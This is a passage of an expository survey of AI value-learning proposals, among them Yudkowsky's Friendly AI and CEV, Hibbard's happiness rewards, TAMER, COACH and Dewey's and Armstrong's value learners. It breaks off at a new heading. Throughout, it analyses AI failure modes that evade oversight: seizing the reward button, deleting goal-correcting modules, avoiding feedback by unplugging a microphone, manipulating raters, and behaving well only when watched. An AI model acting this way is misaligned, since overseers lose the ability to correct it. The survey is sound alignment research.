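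The belief in equality is one shaper here. Yudkowsky traced it to a general human demand, which he called moral symmetry, that special treatment rest on some special attribute. He traced that demand in turn to the habit of expecting everything, including a moral judgement, to have a cause.

An AI that learns the shapers as well as the judgements can correct its teachers' mistakes. Suppose the programmer tells the desk robot to throw away the notes because she believes she has scanned them, but the scanner jammed. A robot that knew only her verdict would throw them away, but if it also knows the shaper behind the verdict, which is that she doesn't want to lose information, it can replace her false belief and keep the notes. Shapers also affect each other. For example, people tend to trust a moral idea less once they realise that it spread by appealing to hatred.

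The shapers explain why the AI has its goals, but they are not themselves goals that the AI tries to satisfy. If it tried to make the universe more "morally symmetric", it would be misunderstanding what the shapers are for.

People often can't explain their own objections. When a programmer says that something seems like a bad idea but she isn't sure she knows all her reasons, the AI records an anchor. Programmers who make an ordinary affirmation ask the AI to trust them until they can explain it, while an anchor is a request for the AI to find the explanation itself, by questioning them, by inference or, if it is a superintelligence, by scanning their brains. If the reason she gave turns out to be a fallacy, the AI still gives her objection some weight, because she may have had a better reason that she couldn't put into words.

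Anchors are easy to misuse. If the programmers attach one to everything they worry about, the AI will correctly trace them all to the programmers' nervousness. If it then decides the nervousness is unjustified, all the anchors lose their force together. Yudkowsky was even more wary of anchors in favour of an action, since the AI might accept any argument for the approved conclusion.

All this requires an intelligent learner. Yudkowsky expected a young AI's guesses about shapers to be useless, or right only by coincidence. He conceded that they might still be useless when the AI first became able to improve itself very rapidly. This is a serious weakness, because the programmers might have no later chance to correct it.

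### Errors in the design itself

Knowledge of shapers won't help if the programmers have built the goal system badly. Yudkowsky's most ambitious idea, causal validity semantics, was that the AI should regard its entire design, including its source code, as the result of what its programmers were trying to do. If an AI means to type "friendly" and a stray "q" appears after "fr", it deletes the "q". It should likewise correct a bug in its goal system or a bit flipped by radiation. If the programmers decide that causal validity semantics was itself a mistake, the AI should ideally agree and rewrite itself again.

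The rule is that effects cannot have greater validity than their causes. Yudkowsky wanted it for the case where an AI begins to suspect that human ethics is fundamentally wrong. The AI got its purposes from humans, so the suspicion applies to those purposes too. To follow some other morality, it has to explain where that morality comes from.

The rule discredits everything if one follows it back far enough. Nothing on the lifeless early Earth had a valid purpose, so either some invalid cause had a valid effect or nothing is valid today. Yudkowsky replied that a rule that eliminates everything also eliminates itself and any reason to apply it, though he admitted to being "still slightly shaky on this part". He offered "renormalization" in place of an ultimate foundation. In renormalization, the whole network of shapers is used to judge each of its parts and its own history.

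A year later, Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: QUES: CFAI +*, sketched a conversation with such an AI on the SL4 mailing list. The programmer explains that horrified programmers are a sign of a design error, but that preventing horror isn't the goal. Selfish programmers might be horrified if their AI became altruistic and wouldn't make them kings of the world. They would change their minds if they became more intelligent, but the programmer facing a universe full of his own copies would still be horrified.

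The AI answers that it can memorise this advice, but its foundations would probably override the advice in a real conflict. Telling it that any of its beliefs might be wrong hardly helps, because doubting everything gives it no particular reason to side with the programmers. It accepts the advice only after the programmer points out that wrongly agreeing with people is usually a recoverable error, while wrongly defying them is not. Yudkowsky added that anyone having a conversation like this would be in a lot of trouble, because an AI that could follow it should have learned these things long before.

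### What would make a hypothesis about Friendliness true?

The color of the sky determines whether the hypothesis that the sky is blue is true. It is less obvious what makes it true that throwing away notes is unFriendly. The programmer's statement can't make it true, since she may be wrong, and her satisfaction can't either. Yudkowsky also didn't want the answer to depend on her personal philosophy. He wanted AIs with different programmers to converge on the same result.

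His answer was that the target rests on causes that all humans share. He divided a person into features that at least 99 percent of people have, abilities whose strength varies along a bell curve, and personal beliefs and memories. The final target should draw on the shared features and the distribution of abilities, and on nothing from the programmers' own personalities. He proposed superimposing the preferences of billions of people to produce one target. He expected selfish preferences to mostly cancel, because each person favours somebody different, and altruistic preferences to reinforce each other.

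Suppose three people have to divide twelve sweets. If each wants all twelve, the average of their wishes is four sweets each, so their selfishness cancels out. But suppose two of them despise the third. Those two want six sweets each and none for him, while he wants an equal division. The average gives the two of them about 5.3 sweets each and leaves him about 1.3. A majority vote, which was Yudkowsky's way of settling the most basic questions of fairness, would leave him nothing.

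Superimposing preferences therefore removes those that differ from person to person, but not the prejudices that many people share. Yudkowsky could reply that such a prejudice would not survive the demand for a justification. In that case the shapers remove the shared prejudices, and the program has to identify the right shapers.

*Creating Friendly AI* doesn't give programmers a way to compute the target. That would require a list of the shared features, a way to measure and combine them, and a rule for which ones count. When a reader asked for evidence about the shared moral features, Yudkowsky answered that he had argued only that some set of them exists, without naming a specific set. He pointed to the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides, who had explained why complex adaptations are almost always common to a whole species. But people could share every moral adaptation and still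 reach different moral conclusions, just as almost everyone is born able to learn a language but not everyone learns the same one.

It is also unclear which shared features should count, since people have a capacity for hatred as well as for sympathy. Yudkowsky left the choice to the shaper network, but a network that evaluates itself can reach more than one stable outcome. An AI might start with the principles that only those who can keep agreements matter and that everyone who can suffer matters. If it gives more weight to the first, it may discard the second as sentimental, and if the weights are reversed, it may discard the first as callous. Either way, it will approve of the result, which depends on weights it got from its programmers.

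Yudkowsky thought that two AIs with different programmers would "quite probably" end up identical if both programmers wanted this, but he offered no proof. He was willing to accept a weaker result, in which the AIs agree at least as much as people do that nobody should exterminate humanity to solve the Riemann hypothesis, and any remaining differences matter far less to each person than the benefits everyone gets.

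Once the AI can predict everything the programmers will type, their statements no longer give it any evidence. Yudkowsky called this point the Bayesian Boundary. Beyond it, the AI should do what the programmers would have asked for if they had valid reasons, whether or not they ask. The AI can't work that out from external reference semantics alone, so he wanted shapers and causal validity in place well before then.

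### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Three years after the original design, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) redefined the target. It begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, which is actually in box B. Fred's decision is A, but his "volition" is B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. The new target is the volition of humanity as a whole, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together, as far as their wishes would then agree.

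The new definition can deal with hatred. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also hopes to become somebody who hates no one. If the AI extrapolates that hope, the desire to kill Steve disappears. Similarly, the two people who wanted all the sweets might give up their prejudice if they wished to be fairer. Without that wish, the prejudice might well remain.

Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong and clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 percent. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

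The programmers' statements thus lose their special position as evidence. The AI instead uses whatever it knows about everybody's minds, possibly including complete readouts of their brains. Yudkowsky thought the programmers deserved no more say than anyone else, though they would still have to write the first version of the procedure. He intended that version as an "initial dynamic" for finding out what people would want to replace it with.

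This definition is clearer than the one from 2001, but it is hardly closer to a program. The AI takes what it knows about Fred's brain, does "something complicated", and produces Fred's volition. Yudkowsky joked that the same name could apply to a process that imagines Fred as a potted plant and decodes the waving of his leaves. He recognised that different reasonable starting procedures might reach different stable results, which is the same difficulty as with the two principles. Within two days, he also decided that part of the essay was obsolete because he had confused a procedure for choosing the future with a description of a nice place to live.

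In *What I Think, If Not Why* (December 2008), Yudkowsky still defended a target of this kind and insisted that the programmers must not impress their own values on the AI. The economist Robin Hanson objected that choosing a certain procedure still expresses the programmers' own preference, and that many people would regard imposing it on the world as an act of war. Yudkowsky replied that somebody who divides a pie into equal shares is not on the same moral level as somebody who seizes all of it, even if both are acting on their values. This is a good defence of the procedure's fairness, but the result still depends on the programmers, since a team with a different idea of fairness would start from a different procedure.

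### What Yudkowsky later thought of the 2001 design

In June 2002, Yudkowsky was still tentatively willing to call the design "structurally inescapable". He reasoned that anything he could imagine going wrong with it should also look wrong to the AI, given what it knew about fallible programmers. He had gone two years without finding a flaw, which he considered a fairly good record.

By the end of that year, he had changed his mind about his plans in general. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled realising that he had to stop and say he didn't know how to do this yet. He had argued carefully for going ahead without complete knowledge, and he concluded that the risk he had wanted to accept would have killed him. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), he described the Friendly AI of 2001 as a contingency plan added to his older strategy of building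 any superintelligence as fast as possible. He blamed his younger self for wanting to start programming as soon as there was enough money.

Those posts are about his strategy and don't discuss external reference semantics by name. *My Naturalistic Awakening* comes closer. One of the ideas he gave up there was that an AI could realise its goals aren't what its programmers meant, and the design depends on that idea.

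Yudkowsky assessed this early work most directly in the 2004 essay. He wrote that he had started by asking what would happen if the programmers didn't get the AI's goals right on the first try. An agent with a fixed utility function won't let anyone change it, so he looked for a correctable one that would stay correctable as the AI rewrote itself. He knew the mathematics but not the standard terms, and made up "silly names" for things. He could see the foundations of extrapolated volition in the work, but said that as a theory it was "not even close" to right.

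## Human approval used as a reward

A simpler design uses human approval, such as a smile or a "well done", as the machine's reward. The machine tries to get as much approval as possible, regardless of what people are approving of.

A desk robot built this way would keep the handwritten notes only while the programmer was watching.

### Machines that love people

Bill Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), published in the same year as *Creating Friendly AI*, proposed giving very capable machines an innate love of all humans. Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, expected intelligent machines within about 100 years. He didn't want to constrain them with laws like Isaac Asimov's, because he thought laws are always ambiguous and worried that a superintelligent machine would look for loopholes. He thought learning requires values, which in humans are emotions, so designers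 should choose the machines' emotions.

In his plan, engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines as the source of reinforcement, positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy. The more intelligent machines would also learn to predict future happiness, and these predictions would count as values.

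Hibbard warned against rewarding a machine for raising a single number such as average happiness, because it might earn reward by causing the deaths of unhappy people. Suppose three people score 8, 7 and 0 on a scale from −10 to 10. Their average is 5, and it rises to 7.5 if the third person dies. In 2006 Hibbard suggested counting the dead as maximally unhappy, which would change the third person's score to −10 and lower the average to about 1.7. But a machine could still raise the average to about 8.3 by rewiring the third person's brain to feel a constant 10.

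Hibbard drafted his idea as a law in May 2003, after Yudkowsky challenged supporters of AI regulation to name one specific rule. The law would require any learning machine above a certain computing power to have "human happiness" as its only initial reinforcement value. Experts in human behaviour would train the happiness recogniser.

### The smiling-faces objection

Yudkowsky replied that drugs would satisfy this rule, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The system would seem to work as long as it was too weak to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight. In a book chapter he circulated as a draft in 2006, his example was instead a galaxy covered in tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

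Such figures would earn the machine a high score because each one needs so little matter. A 70-kilogram person contains enough matter for 70 billion figures weighing a microgram each. If the machine adds up recognised happiness, and the recogniser gives each figure only a millionth of the score of a happy person, the figures together still score 70,000 times as much as the person. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) explains the general pattern, in which a powerful optimiser pushes whatever its goal leaves out to extremes if that increases its score. Hibbard's goal leaves out the size and moral worth of whatever is smiling.

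Hibbard answered in 2003 that any real intelligence has a detailed model of the world. He argued that it would come to connect happiness with family, food, freedom and friends, as a baby's simple liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. He said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice was a simple value for him, but that he had never considered drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

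This example undermines his argument. He rejects the doll because he cares about his wife as well as the sound, but the machine would care only about the sound. A better model of the world would give it more ways to produce that sound. Yudkowsky had already argued in December 2002 that human moral complexity came from specific evolutionary pressures, and that designers would have to transfer it to an AI because it would not emerge from reinforcement alone.

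Hibbard's stronger objection, in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), was that Yudkowsky's machine was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face, a distinction even simple neural networks can learn.

Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as the user wants. A superintelligence would easily see that a smiley differs from a face. Whether both count as "happy" depends on the rule it has learned, and a rule that includes smileys can fit all the training examples. A young AI can't make molecular smileys, so nobody corrects it for making them. Once it can, the vast number of smileys will outweigh people's frowns.

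*Magical Categories* expands on this with an old story that may not be true. Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photos of forest with camouflaged tanks and 50 without. It then classified another 100 photos perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

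Yudkowsky also counted the possible rules. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) possible rules for dividing them into smiles and everything else. Each labelled image eliminates only half of the remaining rules. No realistic training set can single out one rule, so the choice depends almost entirely on the learner's built-in preference for some rules over others.

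The counting argument shows that labels alone don't guarantee that a machine will learn to classify as humans do, but it doesn't show that the machine will choose a bad rule. People face the same number of possible rules and still mostly agree about what a smile is. Hibbard made this point, and argued that a machine rewarded for agreeing with humans would learn to classify as they do. He was also right that trainers could include smileys among the negative examples.

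The designers would then have to anticipate the next easy imitation as well. Each patch closes one route to a high score, but the machine keeps searching for others. Soares described how such patches fail: if the designers insist on real humans, the machine may drug them, and if the designers forbid drugs, it may stimulate the pleasure centres of the humans' brains directly.

Yudkowsky's best argument applies even if the machine recognises exactly the expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. It could still fix people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies of them. Hibbard's reply about accuracy doesn't address this, because the machine would be correctly recognising smiles on people who weren't happy.

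Yudkowsky and Hibbard also disagreed about whether the machine would keep responding to human feedback. In December 2002, Yudkowsky extended his argument about fixed supergoals to reinforcement learners, claiming that one able to modify itself would delete the module that adjusts its goals. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky was ignoring the simulation model a good reinforcement learner needs, but Yudkowsky had already assumed that the learner had one.

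Yudkowsky's conclusion follows for a machine that judges futures by its current values. A machine that values future reinforcement itself has a reason to seize control of the module (wireheading), but no reason to delete it.

Yudkowsky then asked how Hibbard's design would recover if happiness turned out not to be what people really wanted. Under the design in *Creating Friendly AI*, a programmer who realised this could tell the AI, and it would treat her statement as evidence about what its goals should be, but Hibbard's machine would register only that she was unhappy.

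Hibbard fairly complained that *Creating Friendly AI* did not rigorously define terms such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken". Yudkowsky agreed that the work was "confessedly incomplete" and said that a finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, sensory information and computations. By June 2006, he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in the work that he still considered correct, apart from a standard result about the value of information. Hibbard had at least specified a signal that engineers could try to measure. Yudkowsky was right that maximising it would be dangerous, but he had no working alternative.

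### Hibbard's changes of design

By 2004, Hibbard had replaced the hard-wired recogniser with a set of learning processes that would continually relearn what humans and their happiness look like, reinforced by the agreement of the humans it currently recognised. A second set would learn behaviour, reinforced by happiness as the first set defined it.

This would let people correct the machine about smileys after it started work. But the recogniser also determines whose agreement counts. If it ever classifies an imitation as a person, the imitation's agreement can help train it. Yudkowsky predicted that this machine would mass-produce cheap objects that look like programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

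Hibbard (2012) later admitted to a different mistake in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. He wrote that the AI would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy, and he called this an instance of a general problem with reinforcement learning that Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey had described. He still rejected the smiley-face argument, though he now considered it moot. Soares therefore overstated the concession when he wrote that Hibbard had acknowledged the flaw of building cheap animatronic figures. Still, modifying people and replacing them with figures would both raise measured happiness by changing what the recogniser is measuring.

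Hibbard's later design, proposed in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), was meant to remove the machine's reason for rewiring people. The machine would learn human values statistically and use a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at another time. Suppose the machine could rewire the programmer tonight so that she'd be delighted with everything tomorrow. Tomorrow's programmer would approve, but the machine would evaluate that future from the perspective of today's programmer, who would object.

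Using today's people as judges is a real improvement, because the machine can no longer get a better verdict by changing the people who judge it. It brings Hibbard much closer to treating approval as evidence. The machine still has to predict correctly what today's programmer would think of futures she has never imagined, and this approach also preserves the judges' present mistakes. Hibbard discussed AI that adapts as humanity's values evolve, but the more freely the machine updates its judges, the more it can gain by influencing them.

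### TAMER predicts the trainer's rating

Meanwhile, other researchers were using approval as a reward in much smaller systems. As early as 2001, Isbell and colleagues worked on Cobot, a software agent that received rewards from chat users. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) surveys this work. In such systems, human feedback can supplement the environment's reward or replace it.

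TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, is a particularly simple example that Knox and Stone published in 2009. It works as follows:

1. A person watches the agent and rates what it does as −1, 0 or +1.
2. The agent stores each rating as a label for that action in that situation.
3. A regression fits a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the rating for action a in situation s.
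4. In each new situation, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent tries to maximize its total reward over time, but a TAMER agent tries to maximize only the next rating. This makes sense if the trainer already takes an action's consequences into account when she rates it. It also makes TAMER much less prone to the schemes that worried Yudkowsky, since the agent doesn't plan ahead to get more approval later.

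Suppose the desk robot describes each sheet by whether it is handwritten and whether it is yellow. The programmer gives +1 when it throws away a white printout and −1 when it throws away a yellow handwritten note. The robot fits the formula

predicted rating = 1 + a × handwritten + b × yellow

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Any a and b that add up to −2 fit both ratings perfectly, but they lead to different predictions for other sheets:

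| a | b | Throwing away a white handwritten note | Throwing away a yellow printout |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

If keeping a sheet has a predicted rating of 0, the robot in the top row keeps all handwritten notes, while the robot in the middle row throws away the white ones and keeps yellow printouts. The −1 means that this action was wrong in this situation. A few more ratings would separate handwriting from colour, but the programmer might have objected because a friend wrote the note or because she hadn't finished reading it. The robot's features include neither reason, and a rating can't express them. In Yudkowsky's design, the AI could have asked the programmer why she objected.

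Warnell and colleagues (2018) replaced the simple regression with a deep neural network, in a version called deep TAMER. They also had the human trainers perform the task themselves, and the trained agent did better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a trainer doesn't need to perform a task expertly, only to judge the agent's behaviour accurately. This gives some hope that machines can learn from less capable teachers. But the agent takes the action predicted to get the trainer's highest rating, so where the trainer's judgement is consistently wrong, the agent will learn the same mistakes.

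Other systems combine ratings with a reward from the environment. DQN-TAMER trains a TAMER agent and an ordinary reinforcement learner in parallel and averages their policies. In Human Intervention RL, a person blocks catastrophic actions during training, and a classifier learns to block similar ones. A block works like a strong negative rating, and the person gives no positive ratings.

### What people mean by a rating

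The same −1 can also mean that an action is wrong, whatever its exact value. Griffith and colleagues (2013) used this interpretation in a system called Advise, which assumes that the trainer's "right" or "wrong" is correct with probability C. If an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the system gives it the probability

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.9, after a single "wrong" there is a 10 percent probability that throwing the note away is right. This is Bayes' rule with a starting probability of 50 percent, so Advise treats approval as evidence. The desk robot in the first example reached 50 percent after the same objection only because it had started 90 percent sure that throwing notes away was fine.

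Advise is a modest version of Yudkowsky's idea, since it treats feedback as evidence only about whether an action is the best one in a given situation. It also takes the trainer's reliability as given, so five "right" labels and four "wrong" ones have the same effect as a single "right", even though a trainer who was 90 percent reliable would produce such a split less than 1 percent of the time. Advise outperformed other methods on simulated feedback, and Cederborg and colleagues (2015) validated it with human trainers.

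People may also rate progress. If the programmer gives +1 each time a printout reaches the recycling tray, ten printouts earn 10 points. A robot that adds up ratings could earn 100 by removing one printout and putting it back a hundred times, unless she remembers to give −1 for each removal. TAMER avoids planning such loops because it doesn't add up ratings. But if the programmer responds to what she expects the robot to do next, TAMER will still attach her rating to the wrong action.

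Another problem is that trainers often stop praising behaviour they have come to expect. Suppose the robot gets +1 the first three times it keeps a note, then hears nothing the next seven times and records each silence as 0. Its average rating for keeping notes falls to 0.3. If it once got +1 for pushing a note to the edge of the desk, TAMER will now choose that instead, even though the programmer is still happy with how it keeps notes.

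MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) designed COACH, or Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, around this feature of human feedback. It interprets a rating as an advantage, meaning how much better or worse an action is than what the agent would usually do:

advantage of an action = value of the action − average value under the current policy

If keeping a note is worth 0 and throwing it away is worth −5, a robot that does each half the time averages −2.5, so keeping the note has an advantage of +2.5. Once the robot keeps notes 90 percent of the time, its average is −0.5 and the advantage of keeping one falls to +0.5. When it always keeps them, the advantage is 0, so keeping a note no longer earns praise from the programmer.

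COACH uses the rating directly to adjust the policy. A positive rating makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. A rating of 0 doesn't change the policy, so the robot keeps what it has learned when the trainer gives no feedback.

COACH isn't always better than TAMER, because some trainers may give the same rating to the same action every time. Using simulated feedback, MacGlashan and colleagues found that the convergence of these algorithms depends critically on getting the kind of feedback they assume. Zhang and colleagues add that the kind of feedback can vary with the task, the trainer and the instructions she receives. They suggest an agent that infers how its trainer gives feedback and adapts to her. If such an agent got a 0, it would have to consider both that the programmer doesn't care what happens to the note and that she cares a great deal but expected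 the robot to keep it.

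## Agents that are uncertain about their own utility function

In 2007 Tim Freeman, a contributor to the SL4 mailing list, proposed an AI that would infer people's utility functions by watching what they do. It would generate many possible explanations of everybody's behaviour, each with a guess about what people believe and want. Each explanation's starting probability would come from the speed prior, which favours explanations that are short and quick to compute, so the simplest explanations that fit the behaviour would count most.

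In *UCaRtMaAI paper*, Freeman (2007) answered a question from the computer scientist Wei Dai about a person who asks the AI for an apple. What the person hopes to achieve by asking depends on what he expects the AI to do, which depends on what the AI thinks he expects, and so on. Freeman replied that each explanation of the person's behavior contains one guess about what he thinks the AI will do. Any further reasoning about each other's expectations has to fit inside that guess, and the preference for simple explanations keeps it short. Freeman couldn't say which apple the AI would fetch, because that depends on how the person has behaved in the past.

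Wei Dai's second question was how to compare utility between people. Multiplying someone's utility function by a positive constant doesn't change their behaviour, so one can't tell from behaviour how much one person's gain counts against another's. Freeman restricted utilities to whole numbers in a fixed range, say from 0 to 1023, which rules out many constants because they would push a value out of range. This narrows the problem but doesn't solve it. If an explanation gives the programmer utilities from 0 to 10, one can still multiply them by any whole number up to 102, and she would then count for 102 times as much. The scale therefore depends on the preference for simplicity, and there is no obvious reason why the result should be fair.

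The AI would then combine people's utilities, with separate weights for helping and harming. Freeman (2007) explained in *Compassion vs Respect; Exponential discounting of utility* that with equal weights, the AI would take money or even internal organs from one person to give to somebody who needed them slightly more. If harm counted far more than help, the AI would do almost nothing, because most actions harm someone a little. He guessed that harm should count about ten times as much as help. To get a better figure, he suggested showing videos of violent crime to the AI and comparing its estimates of the victims' losses and the attackers' gains.

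In *AI Motivated by Compassion and Respect*, the blogger Peter (2007) thought the scheme came close to what people would need if they had unlimited computing power. But he found no clear explanation of how the AI would infer utility functions from behaviour, though he hadn't read Freeman's code. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed that an AI can't separate a person's goals from her way of pursuing them by observing behaviour alone, and that adding a reasonable preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. For example, if the programmer throws a note away, she may want it gone and be acting sensibly, or she may want to keep it and be acting carelessly.

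### Dewey's agent in three steps

The agent in Dewey's 2011 paper also has many candidate utility functions, but Dewey doesn't say where they come from. He derived the agent from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, by changing one term of the formula twice.

The agent takes an action, receives an observation, and repeats this until a final step m. Let h be the history so far, meaning every action and observation up to now, and let a be the action it is considering at step k. Let f be one complete future, which begins with h, continues with a and runs to step m. The agent gives each such future a probability P(f | h, a), on the assumption that it will choose its later actions by the same rule. The first version of the agent picks the action a that maximises

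Σ_f P(f | h, a) × (r_k + … + r_m)

where Σ_f means a sum over all the futures, and r_k to r_m are the rewards the agent receives from now on.

Dewey rejected this version because the rewards come from outside the agent, as part of what it observes. The formula adds them up but includes nothing about their purpose. Suppose the programmer gives the desk robot 1 point for each of 50 sheets it handles properly. If the robot has a 10 percent chance of seizing the reward button and pressing it 1,000 times, trying to do so has an expected value of 100 points, compared with 50 for handling the sheets. More careful training doesn't remove the problem, since good behaviour remains a means to rewards. A more capable robot would have a better chance of seizing the button.

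The second version replaces the sum of rewards with a fixed utility function U, which scores the whole history:

Σ_f P(f | h, a) × U(f)

Seizing the button no longer helps the robot, because U can give a low score to a future in which the robot holds the button and the notes are in the bin. Dewey rejected the objection that U is just a reward the agent calculates for itself, because an agent that maximizes reward predicts what the person with the button will do tomorrow and may try to change what that person does, while an agent with U scores tomorrow using the function it has today.

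Two difficulties remain. U depends only on the agent's actions and observations, so if it gives a high score to camera images of a clear desk, a photograph of a clear desk placed in front of the camera may score just as high. Somebody also still has to write U by hand, which value learning was supposed to make unnecessary.

The third version, the value learner, replaces U with an average over a pool of utility functions:

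Σ_f P(f | h, a) × Σ_U U(f) × P(U | f)

P(U | f) is the probability that U is the right function, given everything that happens in the future f. The agent scores each future with every function in the pool and weights each score by this probability.

The desk robot needs two candidate utility functions, one that is right if W is true and one that is right if W is false. Throwing a handwritten note away is worth −5 under the first and +1 under the second. Before any feedback, the weighted average is again 0.4, so the robot throws the note away. Suppose the programmer objects to 90 percent of harmful actions and 5 percent of harmless ones. Her "No" raises the probability of W to 67 percent. Throwing the note away is now worth about −3, so the robot keeps it.

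The formula also gives the robot a reason to ask. With a perfect answer, it would throw the note away in the 90 percent of cases where that is harmless and keep it in the rest. This is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, or 0.5 more than acting without asking. With the imperfect programmer, asking still adds about 0.4. The robot gains from learning which function is right before it acts, so nobody has to add curiosity as a separate goal.

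### A mistake that makes the agent avoid learning

This result depends on scoring each future with the probabilities that will hold in that future. Armstrong (2015) showed in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* how easily a designer can accidentally use today's probabilities instead.

Suppose the desk robot makes this mistake while considering whether to ask for a perfect answer. It has a 90 percent chance of hearing "harmless" and throwing the note away, which is worth 0.4 by today's probabilities, and a 10 percent chance of hearing "harmful" and keeping the note, which is worth 0. Asking therefore seems worth 0.36, less than the 0.4 for throwing the note away at once. The robot will avoid a free, perfect answer because it expects its later self to act on different values.

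Armstrong took his example from an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent is evenly split between valuing cake and valuing death, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It estimates that asking which value is right is worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask and causes three deaths. Soares described an agent that rates fake happy humans highly and predicts that more training data would lower this rating, so it might remove the part of itself that learns.

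A forum essay, *Value learners & wireheading*, describes a milder case. A drone must deliver a sandwich to someone who is either at home or at work, and it can find out which at a small loss of utility. If the drone judges by its present utility function, which values both places equally, it has no reason to find out. Dewey's formula avoids this error because P(U | f) takes into account whatever the drone learns along the way.

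### Can the agent choose what it will learn?

Dewey also claimed that a value learner can't deliberately make one of its utility functions more probable, provided that its probabilities are well behaved. In symbols, the claim is that for every available action a,

Σ_f P(f | h, a) × P(U | f) = P(U | h)

An honest answer from the programmer passes this test, since on average it doesn't raise or lower the probability of W. The same has to hold if the robot phrases the question differently, asks somebody else, or doesn't ask at all.

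The claim is true if W is a fact about the world that the robot's action can't change, and if the robot correctly accounts for how its action affects the evidence. If it unplugs its microphone, it will hear nothing whether or not W is true, so the silence isn't evidence, the probability stays at 10 percent, and the robot gains nothing.

But somebody has to write the rule P(U | f), and they could easily write "if the robot hears no objection, lower W to 1.2 percent" without mentioning the microphone. Under this rule, if the robot unplugs the microphone, it is sure to hear no objection, so it expects throwing the note away to be worth 0.93. It expects listening honestly to be worth only 0.80, because the programmer might object. The robot therefore unplugs the microphone, although the note is just as likely to matter as before and throwing it away is still worth only 0.4. The robot's numbers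 look like probabilities, but Yudkowsky had warned in 2001 that calling numbers probabilities isn't enough.

Armstrong called the averaging rule "conservation of expected ethics", by analogy with a rule about factual beliefs. He also found that the rule is too weak, because an agent can satisfy it and still want to avoid learning about its values. Suppose the agent that is split between cake and death can make either three of whichever is easy or one of whichever is hard, and will find out which is which before it acts. It plans to make three of the easy one, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If a reliable source then told it that the hard option was the right one, it would make one of those instead, which is worth only 1. It would therefore rather not hear the news, even though the news favours neither cake nor death on average and so satisfies the rule.

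Armstrong's solution was to require the rule to hold given any further fact. Given that cake is easy, for example, the agent must assign death the same probability whether or not it listens to the source. An agent that knows what the source would say must then already believe it, so it gains nothing by avoiding the conversation. Armstrong thought this condition might be too strict to be useful, and he didn't know how to build an agent that met it.

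### Asking the parent with the convenient answer

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) developed this into a general theory in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. In their example, a child asks a parent what career to choose and adopts whatever goal the first parent asked names. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Being a banker is worth 10 if banking is the right goal, and being a doctor is worth 1 if medicine is.

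Suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's score by 1, whichever goal is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father. Asking her is worse for both a future banker and a future doctor, but it lets the child choose the goal that is easier to score on.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's choice of actions can change the average of the reward functions it will end up with. They proved that every riggable process can produce this kind of certain loss, if one relabels the reward functions in a suitable way. A stricter standard is that the process should be uninfluenceable, meaning that the right reward function depends only on the environment and the agent merely finds out which environment it is in. In the notation used above,

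P(U | f) = Σ_μ P(U | μ) × P(μ | f)

where μ is a possible environment. For the desk robot, μ would include whether the programmer still needs her notes. Unplugging the microphone doesn't change that, so under this formula it doesn't help.

They tested the theory in a small grid, where an agent could walk to either parent, to a pile of money (for the banker) or to a stethoscope (for the doctor). Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared an ordinary learner with one that pursued whichever career the mother would name if asked.

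| What the parents would say | Ordinary learner | Its own estimate | Its true score | Score of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner walks to the mother to hear an answer it could have predicted. In the second, it avoids both parents, because it can count half of the banker's reward as long as nobody has told it to be a doctor. The third case isn't riggable, since both parents are equally likely to give either answer. But the agent treats the father's answer as final even when the mother would have disagreed, and so loses more than half of its expected score.

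These environments are tiny, and the researchers wrote the faulty update rules on purpose. The results show what optimal behaviour looks like under such rules, but not how often real designers would write them. Researchers have since seen trained language models manipulate the people who rate them.

### Ways to remove the incentive

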